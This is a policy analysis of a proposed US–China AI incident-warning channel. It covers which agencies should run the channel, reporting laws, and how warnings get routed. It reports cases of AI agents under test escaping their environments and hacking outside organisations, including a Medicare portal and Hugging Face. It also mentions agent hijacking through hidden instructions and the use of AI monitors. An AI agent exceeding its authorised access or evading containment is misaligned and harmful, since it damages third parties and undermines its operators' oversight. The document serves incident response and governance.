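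The hotline is one part of Cantwell's six-point framework, and the framework's domestic measures may matter more to the hotline than the Cold War model does. Cantwell would require independent safety audits before developers release the most dangerous models, and wants developers to report serious failures. Employees who raise concerns would be protected from retaliation. If Congress adopted these proposals, American officials would be more likely to hear about an incident in time to warn anyone.

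LaRoche complains in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two governments lack shared criteria for giving notice. They would need those criteria whichever line they used, and a new channel wouldn't supply them. The governments could also disagree about what counts as an emergency, not just about how to word the criteria. Lonergan notes that Beijing sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's hold on power as well as to international security. If a model spread political rumours to millions of people, Beijing might treat it as an emergency while Washington saw it as ordinary free speech.

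The experts behind the September warning did propose a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. They belong to a joint US–China dialogue whose work feeds into official talks. They also wanted nuclear systems to be off limits and humans to control any cyberattack with serious consequences, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. These limits would make the hotline more useful. If both governments had promised to keep AI away from nuclear command networks, a government warning that an agent had got into one could describe the incident as a breach of the rules rather than a new policy.

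CISS, an international security research centre at Tsinghua University, suggests organising the US–China dialogue around three kinds of risk: misuse by people outside government, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks. Misuse and malfunctions produce incidents that a duty officer could report. Systemic risks, such as an economy's dependence on a few models, mostly build up slowly, so they belong in scheduled meetings.

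The Chinese government already treats AI as a possible source of emergencies. Its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to Karson and Koh. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how the authorities are extending their four phases of emergency response (prevent, warn, respond and recover) to AI, though the practical arrangements for prevention and warning were still under development. In 2026, Xi called for "early warning and emergency response systems", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, a research institute that focuses on AI risk. None of this commits Beijing to warning Washington, but a foreign warning would reach a government that has begun to plan for such events, and a separate AI channel could connect directly to its emergency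 response system.

### What a line between two governments leaves out

Nuclear weapons belong to governments, so a government that sends a nuclear notice is reporting on its own actions. The most advanced AI, however, is in private hands, as Al-Sayed (2026) of the Union of Concerned Scientists notes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*. American companies have little obligation to tell the government about it, and some recent break-ins became known only because the companies reported them. Al-Sayed considers a channel modelled on the nuclear centers pointless unless the companies are regulated.

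Companies do sometimes report AI incidents, but a case from July 2026 shows how much time can pass before they do. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI said that the agent ran on two of its own models, which had behaved in unanticipated ways during an internal test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives this chronology.

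For those five days the public didn't know whose agent it was. Had the victim been a Chinese ministry, American officials might have had nothing useful to say over an AI channel or the existing lines unless OpenAI had already informed them. A separate channel could reduce the delay only if its staff knew whom to call at each large company and the companies answered.

A US–China channel would also leave out third countries. It would not have helped Australia when OpenAI's agent entered its Medicare service. OpenAI called on governments and critical infrastructure operators around the world to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Cantwell also wants the US to share information about serious incidents with its allies.

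Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could bring them into a broader arrangement. However, it is still a proposal with no agreed text, and "disclosure" might only mean publishing a report months later.

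### Would the line decay from lack of use?

The objection to a separate channel with the best evidence is that it would rarely be used. The US–China cyber hotline disappears from the public record within a year of its launch, and the American nuclear center handled only 26 cyber messages in six years. But a rarely used channel can still be valuable. Washington and Moscow used their hotline only dozens of times during the Cold War, and in 1983, twenty years after it opened, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger still called it "invaluable in major crises", according to War on the Rocks.

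Karson and Koh want the AI channel to carry routine messages, but they also want it to be voluntary, and it's hard to have both. The nuclear centers stay busy because treaties oblige governments to send notices. Governments wouldn't have to send anything on the AI line, and the data exchanges that ministers planned alongside the cyber hotline may never have begun.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends frequent contact between technical experts in the two governments about how to assess and reduce the risks of AI models. This is a more promising source of traffic because the experts would have something to discuss even in a year without incidents. The two governments could also agree to send a daily test message, which would reveal no secrets and would show at once if the other end had stopped answering.

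### Choosing the convenient line

With two lines, a government could answer the one that suits it and neglect the other. Beijing has already pointed to existing platforms when American officers wanted to discuss cyber matters with the Chinese military. It could point to a civilian AI channel in the same way if the Pentagon wanted to discuss an armed drone.

The fear that two offices would send conflicting messages is largely speculative. Washington sent Moscow several warnings through different channels in 2016, and they seem to have been broadly similar. A more realistic danger is that one office receives a message and doesn't pass it on, as happened with Norway's notice of a rocket launch in 1995.

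Godek and Elmgren's coordinating group could reduce both dangers by deciding in advance which subgroup or defence channel handles what, and it could compare the messages afterwards. But officials who meet a few times a year can't supervise two lines during an emergency. The offices that run the lines would need to copy each other in on every warning, which is easier to arrange within one government than between two.

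### Suspension and bargaining

In 2022, Beijing suspended several military dialogues over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, including the maritime meetings that Godek and Elmgren take as their model. The dialogues resumed only after Xi and Biden reached an agreement in 2023, the South China Morning Post reported. The maritime meetings are therefore good evidence that a dialogue can resume after a crisis, but weaker evidence that it can continue during one.

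The record only slightly supports Karson and Koh's hope that civilian agencies would be less exposed to political quarrels, because Beijing broke off climate talks at the same time. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated earlier AI talks rather like the climate dialogues, as a way to stabilise relations as well as a technical discussion. This makes the AI dialogue attractive to Beijing while relations are good, but also an obvious thing to suspend when they worsen.

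Karson and Koh think the channel could run either within the new AI dialogue or alongside it. Running it alongside looks safer if the channel has its own agreement, as the US–Russian launch notices do, and keeps its staff when the dialogue's meetings stop.

China might also demand something in return for taking part. Karson and Koh say it has done so with earlier bilateral mechanisms, but they don't name one. They reply that neither side can use the channel to extract concessions if both think they need it about equally, and they see some signs that both do. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which apparently moved the Trump administration towards closer oversight of advanced AI, and Mythos also worried Chinese specialists. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, also urged cooperation on loss of control after talks in China, but they had gone there to argue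 for it.

The events of September are better evidence than any of these impressions. The United States kept chip export controls out of the talks when it proposed the alert system (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), and China agreed to a channel within a week. So Beijing doesn't seem to have won a chip concession for agreeing in principle, though it may still ask for one before the line opens.

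Washington could be reluctant too. American companies' models caused the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents. If that pattern continues, American officials would send most of the early warnings and might question what they were getting in return. Semafor reports that some American sceptics think a dialogue with China could backfire, and that the disagreement doesn't follow party lines.

### Would an annex be quicker?

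Negotiating a new channel takes time; the cyber hotline took 14 months. An annex to an existing agreement might be faster, since the equipment and duty officers are already in place. Governments extended existing lines to new subjects in the 1971 accidents agreement and the 2013 cyber package, but there was no comparable attempt to set up a new line in either case, so we can't tell how much time this saved.

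A quick annex seems less likely between the US and China. The most obvious place for it is the planned memorandum on military crisis communication, but talks on that were already slow in November, and adding AI could delay both the memorandum and the annex.

The governments have also already agreed to establish an AI channel. If they used an existing line instead, they would have to explain the change to each other and probably to their own publics. They could still save time on a separate channel by opening it with a simple text form and a test message, and leaving the harder definitions for later.

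### The costs that either option brings

Only some of the expense comes from having a separate line.

| Cost | Separate AI channel | AI annex to an existing line |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A new secure link, probably text | Almost nothing |
| Duty officers | A new round-the-clock rota in each country | Existing officers, with some training |
| AI experts | On duty or on call | On call |
| Exercises | Needed | Needed |
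| Definitions and message forms | Needed | Needed |
| Reports from companies | Needed | Needed |

The main extra cost of a separate channel is the new rota rather than the equipment. Governments could reduce that cost by having officers at an existing watch centre receive the AI messages. The channel would then keep its own contacts and forms but share the centre's night shift. Under either option, each government would also need the experts, who are scarcer than the officers.

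Agreeing on definitions will take more work than setting up the technical link. The Future Society (2026), reporting on an international roundtable about AI incidents, found that definitions were inconsistent and that the capacity to respond existed "on paper only". A working group of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC is turning the OECD's framework for reporting AI incidents into a standard, according to slides published by NIST, the American standards agency. It lists the minimum information needed to describe an incident. American and Chinese officials could use that list for their first message form, but they would still have to agree on when to send it.

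Each government also needs agencies that can test a model, decide whether an incident crosses the threshold and get permission to act. Without them, the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process", in the words of the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. This is harder for the United States because it replaces many senior officials every time the presidency changes hands.

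Karson and Koh accept that both countries' domestic systems for reporting incidents are underdeveloped, but think waiting for them to mature would take too long. That seems right, because each government would learn from the negotiations what it can't yet find out from its own companies. Al-Sayed sees a similar benefit in short, formatted messages. An official who has to fill in a box for "who operates this system?" will soon find out whether the government has that information.

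## Which ministry should send and receive the message?

The State Department would probably be the best American sender, as long as it had technical staff from the Commerce Department on call. In Beijing, the foreign ministry could receive the message and pass it to the internet regulator. Neither government has announced such an arrangement, and so far the US Treasury has led the American side of the talks. Whichever office is chosen can warn only about incidents it knows of, and an American company whose AI agent breaks into a Chinese ministry may have no duty to tell the US government.

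### Six offices in Washington

No American office combines knowledge of AI, a night shift and the authority to speak to a foreign government. The candidates compare roughly as follows.

| Office | What it knows | Whom it can reach at night | What it can tell a foreign government |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | Diplomacy and formatted notices, little about models | Its own watch officers and embassies | Official messages, as a matter of routine |
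| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | How advanced models behave in tests | Staff at the big AI companies, if they answer | Technical facts, probably after clearance |
| Treasury | Finance, sanctions and trade deals | Chinese economic officials whom Bessent knows | A good deal, while Bessent has Trump's support |
| Pentagon | Weapons and military networks | Commanders, at any hour | Mainly military matters |
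| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Intrusions into civilian networks | Technicians at home and in allied countries | Technical warnings |
| White House | What other offices report to it | Anyone in the government | Anything, including promises |

Karson and Koh favour the State Department partly because it already runs the American nuclear center. They also expect its new Bureau of Emerging Threats to deal with AI models that are good at hacking. But State's watch officers would have to refer every technical question to someone else.

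That somebody would most likely work at CAISI. According to Karson and Koh, it is the government's main contact with the leading AI developers and has agreements with the major American ones to test models before release. It is also supposed to set standards for responding to AI incidents. Slides from NIST's *AI Incident Management* describe two planned workstreams, one on cyberattacks against AI systems and one on misuse and malfunction that could harm national security or public safety. CAISI belongs to NIST, and a standards agency doesn't normally take emergency calls. (Since October, official documents have called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name probably follows from Trump's order of 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House announced that day.)

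CISA knows more than either about computer break-ins, and it has foreign partners. In May 2026, it and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published advice on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). But these are all close allies, and working with them is poor preparation for a call to Beijing. CISA's standing in Washington is also uncertain. Geller (2026) reported that the administration had left the agency out of public discussion of its new AI task force, and that experts warned the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA.

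Trump announced the task force, which he called the "Super Intelligence Force", after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes the task force's job as coordinating federal AI policy and dealing with industry. It might therefore be a good body to decide which agency should run the line, but it would be a worse one to run the line itself, because White House staff leave with the president and have many other emergencies to handle.

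The Pentagon has strong technical talent, including at the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes, protects military networks and now has a Super Intelligence Security Center. But the NSA is also America's main eavesdropping agency, so a Chinese official who received a helpful warning from it might lose time worrying about the sender before acting on the warning.

### Who would pick up in Beijing?

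China's foreign ministry can speak for the state, but Karson and Koh say it lacks technical expertise. It also may not have been handling the matter in September, since its spokesman referred a reporter's question about the emergency line to another department.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, is the stronger technical candidate. It issues AI regulations and oversees the security assessments that models undergo before release, so it knows the companies, and it has far more power over them than CAISI has over American ones. Karson and Koh think it could also get a warning to technical staff without first sending it up the political chain. That would be an advantage because junior Chinese officials usually wait for instructions, but nobody has tested whether the CAC would do this after a call from Washington.

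The CAC's power over companies has a drawback, because a Chinese developer that fears punishment might not tell it about an embarrassing escape. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studied nine American industries, including aviation and nuclear power. It found that few reporting systems try both to learn from accidents and to punish those responsible, because people who fear a fine don't volunteer information. American developers may be more open with CAISI, which is not a regulator.

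Economic officials are candidates because they already talk to the other side. Vice-Premier He Lifeng negotiated with Bessent in the 2025 trade talks, and Vice Finance Minister Liao Min took part in early discussions about an AI channel, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit*. Before Trump's May visit, Washington was still waiting for Beijing to name its counterpart.

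The ministries for industry and public security would be useful mainly inside China. The industry ministry supervises telecoms companies and collects reports of software flaws, while the public security ministry can send police to a data centre. It also ran China's end of the 2015 cyber hotline. That made some sense for pursuing hackers, but a police ministry is an odd place to report an accident with no culprit. The armed forces would be the right receiver only for military incidents.

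China's 2025 national emergency plan covers AI security incidents, but an American duty officer would still need to know which agency is authorized to answer and what number to call. The foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Action Plan, also from 2025, supports sharing threat information and building emergency response mechanisms internationally, though Wei and Heim were unsure how Beijing would carry this out.

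### The mismatch in Geneva

The only official AI talks between the two governments under Biden show what can go wrong when the two sides send different kinds of people. Two technology specialists led the American delegation in Geneva on 14 May 2024: Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Their counterpart was Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

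Yang was responsible for the whole relationship with the United States, and AI was one part of it. The Americans mostly wanted to talk about the risks of the technology, but the Chinese summary of the meeting also included a protest against American restrictions on China's AI industry. A department that deals with Washington on everything from Taiwan to tariffs could hardly have left that out. Chinese technology officials also attended, but they didn't lead the talks.

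The *Journal* judged that the process produced limited results, according to Digital Watch. The choice of who chaired doesn't fully explain this. Beijing would have raised the chip controls in any case, and the two governments had many other reasons to distrust each other.

China has since chosen a closer match for its AI dialogue with Britain. Karson and Koh point out that the Chinese co-chair, Sun Xiaobo, directs the foreign ministry's arms control department and is also the ministry's coordinator for AI affairs. Sun and Yang come from the same ministry, so Washington needs to know which department of the foreign ministry will run the line.

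A mismatch between the two agencies matters more on an incident line than in a meeting, because it could delay a warning during the hours when it is most useful. Suppose a CAISI engineer reports that an AI agent has copied some passwords and may still be using them. A diplomat at the other end can't tell whether to disconnect a power company from the internet, so he has to pass the message to a specialist and relay the specialist's questions back. If instead a State Department officer asks a CAC engineer to promise that China won't treat an intrusion as an attack, the engineer has no authority to do so.

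The CAC is both a state regulator and, under another name, an organ of the Communist Party, an arrangement the Chinese call one institution with two names. Karson and Koh advise that it should probably take part as the state body. The staff might be the same either way, but an American official could much more easily defend an agreement with a government regulator than one with a party office. However, real authority in China often lies with the party, so a state official who answers the line may have to ask a party official what to say.

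### Diplomats in front, engineers behind

Karson and Koh's main proposal is that State should lead in Washington with support from CAISI, while the foreign ministry works with the relevant departments of the CAC in Beijing. Diplomats would then face diplomats and engineers would face engineers. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese utility, the warning might travel like this:

1. The company tells CAISI what the agent is, what it can reach and whether anyone has stopped it.
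2. CAISI checks the account and writes the technical part of the message.
3. A State Department officer puts it into the agreed format and sends it.
4. The Chinese foreign ministry confirms receipt and passes the message to the CAC.
5. The CAC alerts the utility and sends its questions back to CAISI.

The handover in the fourth step is the most likely to fail. The foreign ministry would have to recognise an urgent technical message and know whom to wake, and the CAC would need standing permission to answer. Officials could shorten the route by letting the two technical offices talk directly after the first message arrives, with the diplomats copied in.

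Karson and Koh also consider making the CAC the lead host in China, which would connect the channel directly to technical experts and remove a relay. But unless CAISI also took the lead in Washington, the State Department would be writing to a regulator, which would recreate the Geneva problem with the roles reversed.

They also propose an AI Risk Reduction Center, with a director from State and a deputy from CAISI. They borrow the design from the American nuclear center, which pairs a diplomat with a senior military officer. With diplomatic and technical knowledge in one office, the director could decide what the United States was willing to say and the deputy could make sure it was true, without either first having to find a counterpart in another agency.

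A deputy can't work every night, though, so CAISI would have to lend the center several people or keep someone on call. Either would be a burden for an office that also has models to test. A center in Washington also wouldn't settle who handles messages in Beijing. Beijing could set up a matching office, with a foreign ministry director and a CAC deputy, but it would have to get two powerful institutions to work together in one office. It seems more practical to start with the simple pairing and build the center later if there is enough traffic.

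### What if the Treasury keeps the file?

There is a decent case for the Treasury. Bessent got Beijing to agree to a channel, which no diplomat or general had managed, and he can reach both Trump and the people who run China's economic policy. Economic officials also kept meeting through the tariff fight of 2025 because each side needed a deal. China has often refused military calls, so a line that someone in Beijing answers would be useful. The Treasury would also be the natural sender for some incidents, such as an AI agent draining bank accounts or disrupting stock exchanges.

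For most other messages, the Treasury would slow delivery. If it ran the line, its obvious counterpart would be China's finance ministry or the vice-premier's team, neither of which regulates AI models. A warning about a runaway agent would go from the company to CAISI, then to the Treasury, then to Chinese economic officials, and finally to the CAC. The Treasury and the Chinese economic officials would delay the warning without adding any knowledge.

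The Treasury also has much other business with China. In the November speech that described the AI channel, Bessent discussed tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, Chinese purchases of American farm products and a planned "Board of Investment", according to The Straits Times. When one official handles both AI messages and trade, either government can be tempted to delay an AI message until it gets what it wants on trade. The American side kept chip controls out of the September proposal, which suggests that Bessent's team saw this danger, but the temptation will return with every trade dispute.

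Personal access is also hard to hand over. Bessent's successor at the Treasury may know nobody in Beijing and care little about AI. Cabinet members also led the 2015 cyber dialogue, which faded soon after a new administration took over.

The simplest solution is for Bessent to keep leading the dialogue and sign the agreement, while State's watch officers send and receive the messages. The Treasury would have to authorize them in writing beforehand to send certain kinds of notice. Otherwise an officer with an urgent warning would have to find someone at the Treasury to approve it, and the line would be no faster than a phone call from Bessent.

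### The agency has to hear about it first

All of this assumes that a government knows there is something to report. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at such companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened. If they are roughly right, the companies missed most of the escapes. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch the models they test, because the tests produce so much data.

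Even when a company notices an AI incident, the law may give it little reason to tell the US government. According to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California has since added its own reporting requirement.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule under the 2022 cyber reporting law (CIRCIA) | Critical infrastructure companies to CISA | 72 hours after discovering an incident, 24 hours after paying a ransom | Still pending in late September 2026 |
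| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the most advanced models to the state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| China's generative AI rules | AI service providers to the government, about illegal content | Promptly | In force since August 2023 |
| China's cyber incident reporting measures | Network operators to regulators, and in some cases the police | One hour for critical infrastructure, four for most other companies | In force since November 2025 |
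| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers to national regulators | 15 days, or two if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure | The European Commission proposed a delay in 2025 |

The federal rule looks useful, but it has been delayed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) gives the deadlines. The Record's *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away* reported that the final version, due in October 2025, had slipped to May 2026. Key details were still uncertain on 28 September, according to Poireault's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). The rule is also aimed at companies that "become victims" of an incident (*CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). A hospital that suffers an intrusion would report it, but a laboratory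 whose agent caused the intrusion might not have to.

California's law covers the laboratories, but it requires them to report a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. Few of the summer's break-ins would clearly have qualified.

China's deadlines are much shorter, at least on paper. If an American agent entered a Chinese power company, regulators in Beijing could know of an intrusion within an hour or two, while American officials waited for the company responsible for the agent to notice, investigate and decide to call. Australia's government waited months to hear about the Medicare break-in. The first message on a US–China line may therefore be a question from Beijing, and the American duty officer will need a quick way to find out whether any company recognises the agent.

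China's rules also have a gap. The 2023 rules concern illegal content and the 2025 measures concern networks, so a Chinese model that behaved dangerously without producing forbidden text or breaking a computer system could be covered by neither.

An American company that wants to cooperate also has to work out whom to call. In 2024, the national plan for cyber incidents did not specify which agency the owner of a damaged system should contact, according to CISA's *An Update on the National Cyber Incident Response Plan 2024* (2024). A draft issued that December included an annex on voluntary reporting (CISA, 2024). The FBI also wants companies to contact it. On 1 December 2026, its director, Kash Patel, promoted a programme that aims partly to "streamline reporting" of possible intrusions, according to Zurier's *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (2026).

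Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a legal duty to tell one government agency about an AI incident immediately, and within 24 hours at most. The agency could then coordinate an emergency effort to contain it. This deadline would suit a foreign warning line much better than one of 15 days. But Ortega's plan covers models that companies have already released to the public, and the agents that escaped last summer were still being tested. Ortega notes that the plan could in principle extend to models that companies use internally, and after 2026 it would make little sense without that extension.

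NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published on 16 October, sets out ten practices, so far voluntary, for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The ninth is "Notify Government". The others include telling affected parties, keeping evidence, practising for incidents and giving outsiders a way to report an incident to the company. Such a reporting channel could help a foreign victim a good deal, because the victim's technicians could reach the people able to stop the agent without waiting for two governments to make contact.

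A US–China form could also borrow the guidance's definition of a "control incident", which occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. These can include unauthorized payments, unauthorized movement of machinery and hacking, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The NSA (2026) press release refers more narrowly to actions "with real-world impacts", so a company that read only the release might report less.

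Some events that worry both governments fall outside the definition. If a criminal takes over an agent with hidden instructions, the agent is following orders, and the guidance doesn't treat that as the main cause of a control incident. A victim in Shanghai would see the same stolen files whether the agent was hijacked or acted on its own. A notice to a foreign government should therefore let the sender report an agent's actions before anyone knows who, if anyone, ordered them.

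The practices may change what careful companies do, but they are only advice, and a company can ignore them and keep quiet. Responsibilities are also unsettled. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed AI incidents at a NIST workshop in May. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from 2 November, still lists information sharing as future work, along with clarifying what the companies that build AI models, the companies that deploy them and the people who use them are each responsible for.

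## Where should a warning go when one incident spans several domains?

The first warning should go to a single office that is staffed all night, which should immediately copy everyone who may have to act, even if nobody knows yet what went wrong. Officials often can't work out the right channel in the first hour. In 2026 an American company reported its AI agent's intrusion into an Australian government portal as an ordinary software flaw, and a week of unrelated outages in the United States made many people fear an attack.

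### How the Medicare warning got lost

OpenAI's agent was researching medical spending when it broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post relaying the *Guardian*'s reporting, adds a few dates.

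| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has the intrusion on record | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency | 89 |
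| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute have all heard | 93 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

Better routing could have saved at most nine of the first 93 days, because that is how long the warning spent moving around inside the Australian government. OpenAI apparently didn't notice the intrusion for the first 55 days, and then took about four more weeks to tell anyone in Australia.

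A nine-day delay would be disastrous if the agent were active. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours later. It described a "security vulnerability", so they treated it as one and spent the next working days checking that the flaw was real. Checking first is right for a bug report, but when an AI agent has broken in, it delays the people who would ask whether the agent was still running and where else it had been. OpenAI later named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*).

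Australia already had an office that could have taken charge, the National Office of Cyber Security. In May 2024 it learned of an attack on MediSecure, a company that held health data on about 12.9 million Australians. It coordinated the whole government's response until the end of September, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *MediSecure Cyber Security Incident*. In 2026 the office heard about the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email, because OpenAI hadn't sent the email to the office and nobody who read it forwarded it promptly.

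Prime Minister Anthony Albanese mentioned the public inbox when he spoke about the breach (Gulf News, *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’*, 2026). His department, PM&C, then reviewed how the government had handled it. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covered reporting thresholds and pathways, and which agency should pass a warning to which.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but kept the findings secret. One recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and another is to explore legal protection for developers who report incidents and near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). None of this obliges anyone to report yet, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*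 (2026). A deadline would have helped with OpenAI's four weeks of silence, but it would not have made anyone check the inbox more often.

### Other incidents that looked different at first

The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July kept hacking for days. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, published by iTnews, reports people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed only well after the intruder had been contained and the FBI had been alerted. Hugging Face therefore needed the police and computer security specialists first, and OpenAI later. Models from several other companies broke into outside organisations during tests that summer, and the victims would have faced much the same problem.

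On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a statement about the Hugging Face case, explaining that OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability. Five weeks earlier an OpenAI agent had been inside the Medicare portal, and the Australian government did not know.

The November outages caused the opposite problem, because they looked more alarming than they were. Microsoft 365 was disrupted for almost 24 hours from 12 November, and some bank transactions failed, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). On 13 November a fault affected 17 air traffic centers, and airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights. It was the longest nationwide grounding since 11 September 2001, according to The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’* (2026). The same article lists among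 the victims the NSA, which would normally help decide whether an attack was under way.

The FBI found no evidence of malicious activity behind the outages (Williams, *FBI Finds No Cyberattacks Behind Widespread Tech Outages*, 2026). The White House blamed separate failures in patching and upgrading software (EconoTimes, *U.S. Outages Test System Resilience as Officials Reject Coordinated Attack*, 2026). Officials were still trying to calm fears of a cyberattack when ABC News published *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* on 18 November 2026.

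None of these events required a message between Washington and Beijing. But suppose similar ones had involved both countries, with an American agent breaking into Chinese systems or American officials suspecting China of causing the outages. The best channel for a warning would have changed as officials learned more.

| Event | Best channel in the first hour | Best channel once the facts were known |
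|---|---|---|
| An agent enters a government health portal | CERT contacts, since technicians would see only an intrusion | An AI contact who can reach the developer |
| A model under test breaks into a company | CERT contacts and police | An AI contact, with the CERTs still cleaning up |
| Airlines, banks and an intelligence agency have outages in the same week | A military or leaders' line, to ask a question or offer reassurance | CERT contacts if the faulty software is used abroad, otherwise none |

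At both stages, an AI channel would have been the wrong place for a warning about the outages. The Straits Times mentions that pressure from AI may have made systems less resilient, but that should be discussed in a scheduled meeting rather than sent as an alert.

### Sorting by technology, harm or suspect

Governments could sort warnings by the technology that failed, sending AI model problems to the AI channel, computer intrusions to the CERTs and weapon faults to the armed forces. Each warning would then reach someone who understands the system. But the sender has to know that AI was involved, and many incidents involve more than one technology. The Medicare case had both a flawed server and an agent that exploited it. OpenAI's email described both accurately, but it went to the people who fix servers. Sorting by technology would also send the warning about a stray armed drone to an AI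 regulator, when the ship's captain deciding whether to shoot needs it.

Sorting warnings by harm is easier at first, because the victim can see what has stopped working. A hospital's problem goes to the health ministry and a bank's to the finance ministry. This would have worked well in November, when the failures were separate. It works badly when one agent causes problems in several places, because each ministry sees only a small part of the incident and may mistake it for a local fault. The warning also tends to reach people who can repair the damage but can't stop the agent. And if someone has stolen a model but not used it yet, there is no harm to sort by.

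Political leaders will probably care most about who caused the incident. A rule based on the suspected actor would send warnings about a criminal's attack to the police, a company's accident to civilian regulators, and a hostile state's operation to generals or presidents. Proposals for a separate AI channel partly follow this rule, since they exclude attacks that one government attributes to the other. But investigators usually identify the actor last, and the choice of channel reveals whom the sender suspects. If the Pentagon had called the Chinese military on 13 November to ask about grounded flights, Chinese officers would have understood that they were under suspicion, however the caller worded the question.

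All three rules depend on facts that may be missing. In the first ten minutes, the sender would probably do better to ask who might do something irreversible if they heard nothing. If a drone is near a warship, that person is the ship's commander. If an agent is spreading through a power grid, it may be the grid's operators, who could shut down the supply to half a city. The sender can answer this without knowing whether the system was an AI or who controlled it.

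### How to send a warning before anyone knows the cause

A single intake point would spare the sender most of this sorting. Each government would publish one address and one telephone number, and the office behind them would pass every warning to the agencies concerned. But such an address is of little use if staff check it only once a day, as the inbox at Services Australia shows. A single office can also fail, so it needs a backup. In a government as compartmentalised as China's, the duty officer would need standing permission to forward warnings from one ministry to another, or they would be held up at the intake office.

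Once a government has the warning, one channel should lead and the others should receive copies. The lead office talks to the foreign government, while the other offices act on their copies but don't send their own versions. This guards against every office assuming another has called, and against four offices calling with four different accounts. If a supposed software fault turns out to be an attack, the military line should take over the lead, and all the offices should be told.

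Every copy of a warning adds readers who could leak it, so the copies should leave out most of the technical detail. A military command needs to know where the trouble is and whether it is spreading, but not how the agent got past a company's safeguards.

A shared incident number may be the most useful of these measures. The first office to send a notice assigns the number, and every later message about the incident carries it, on whatever line the message travels, along with a serial number of its own. Suppose a CERT and a defence ministry both report the Medicare intrusion to a foreign government. One dates it 18 June and the other 19 June, and both are right because of the time difference. Without a common number, the reader could count two intrusions in two days, which would look much more like a campaign than one would.

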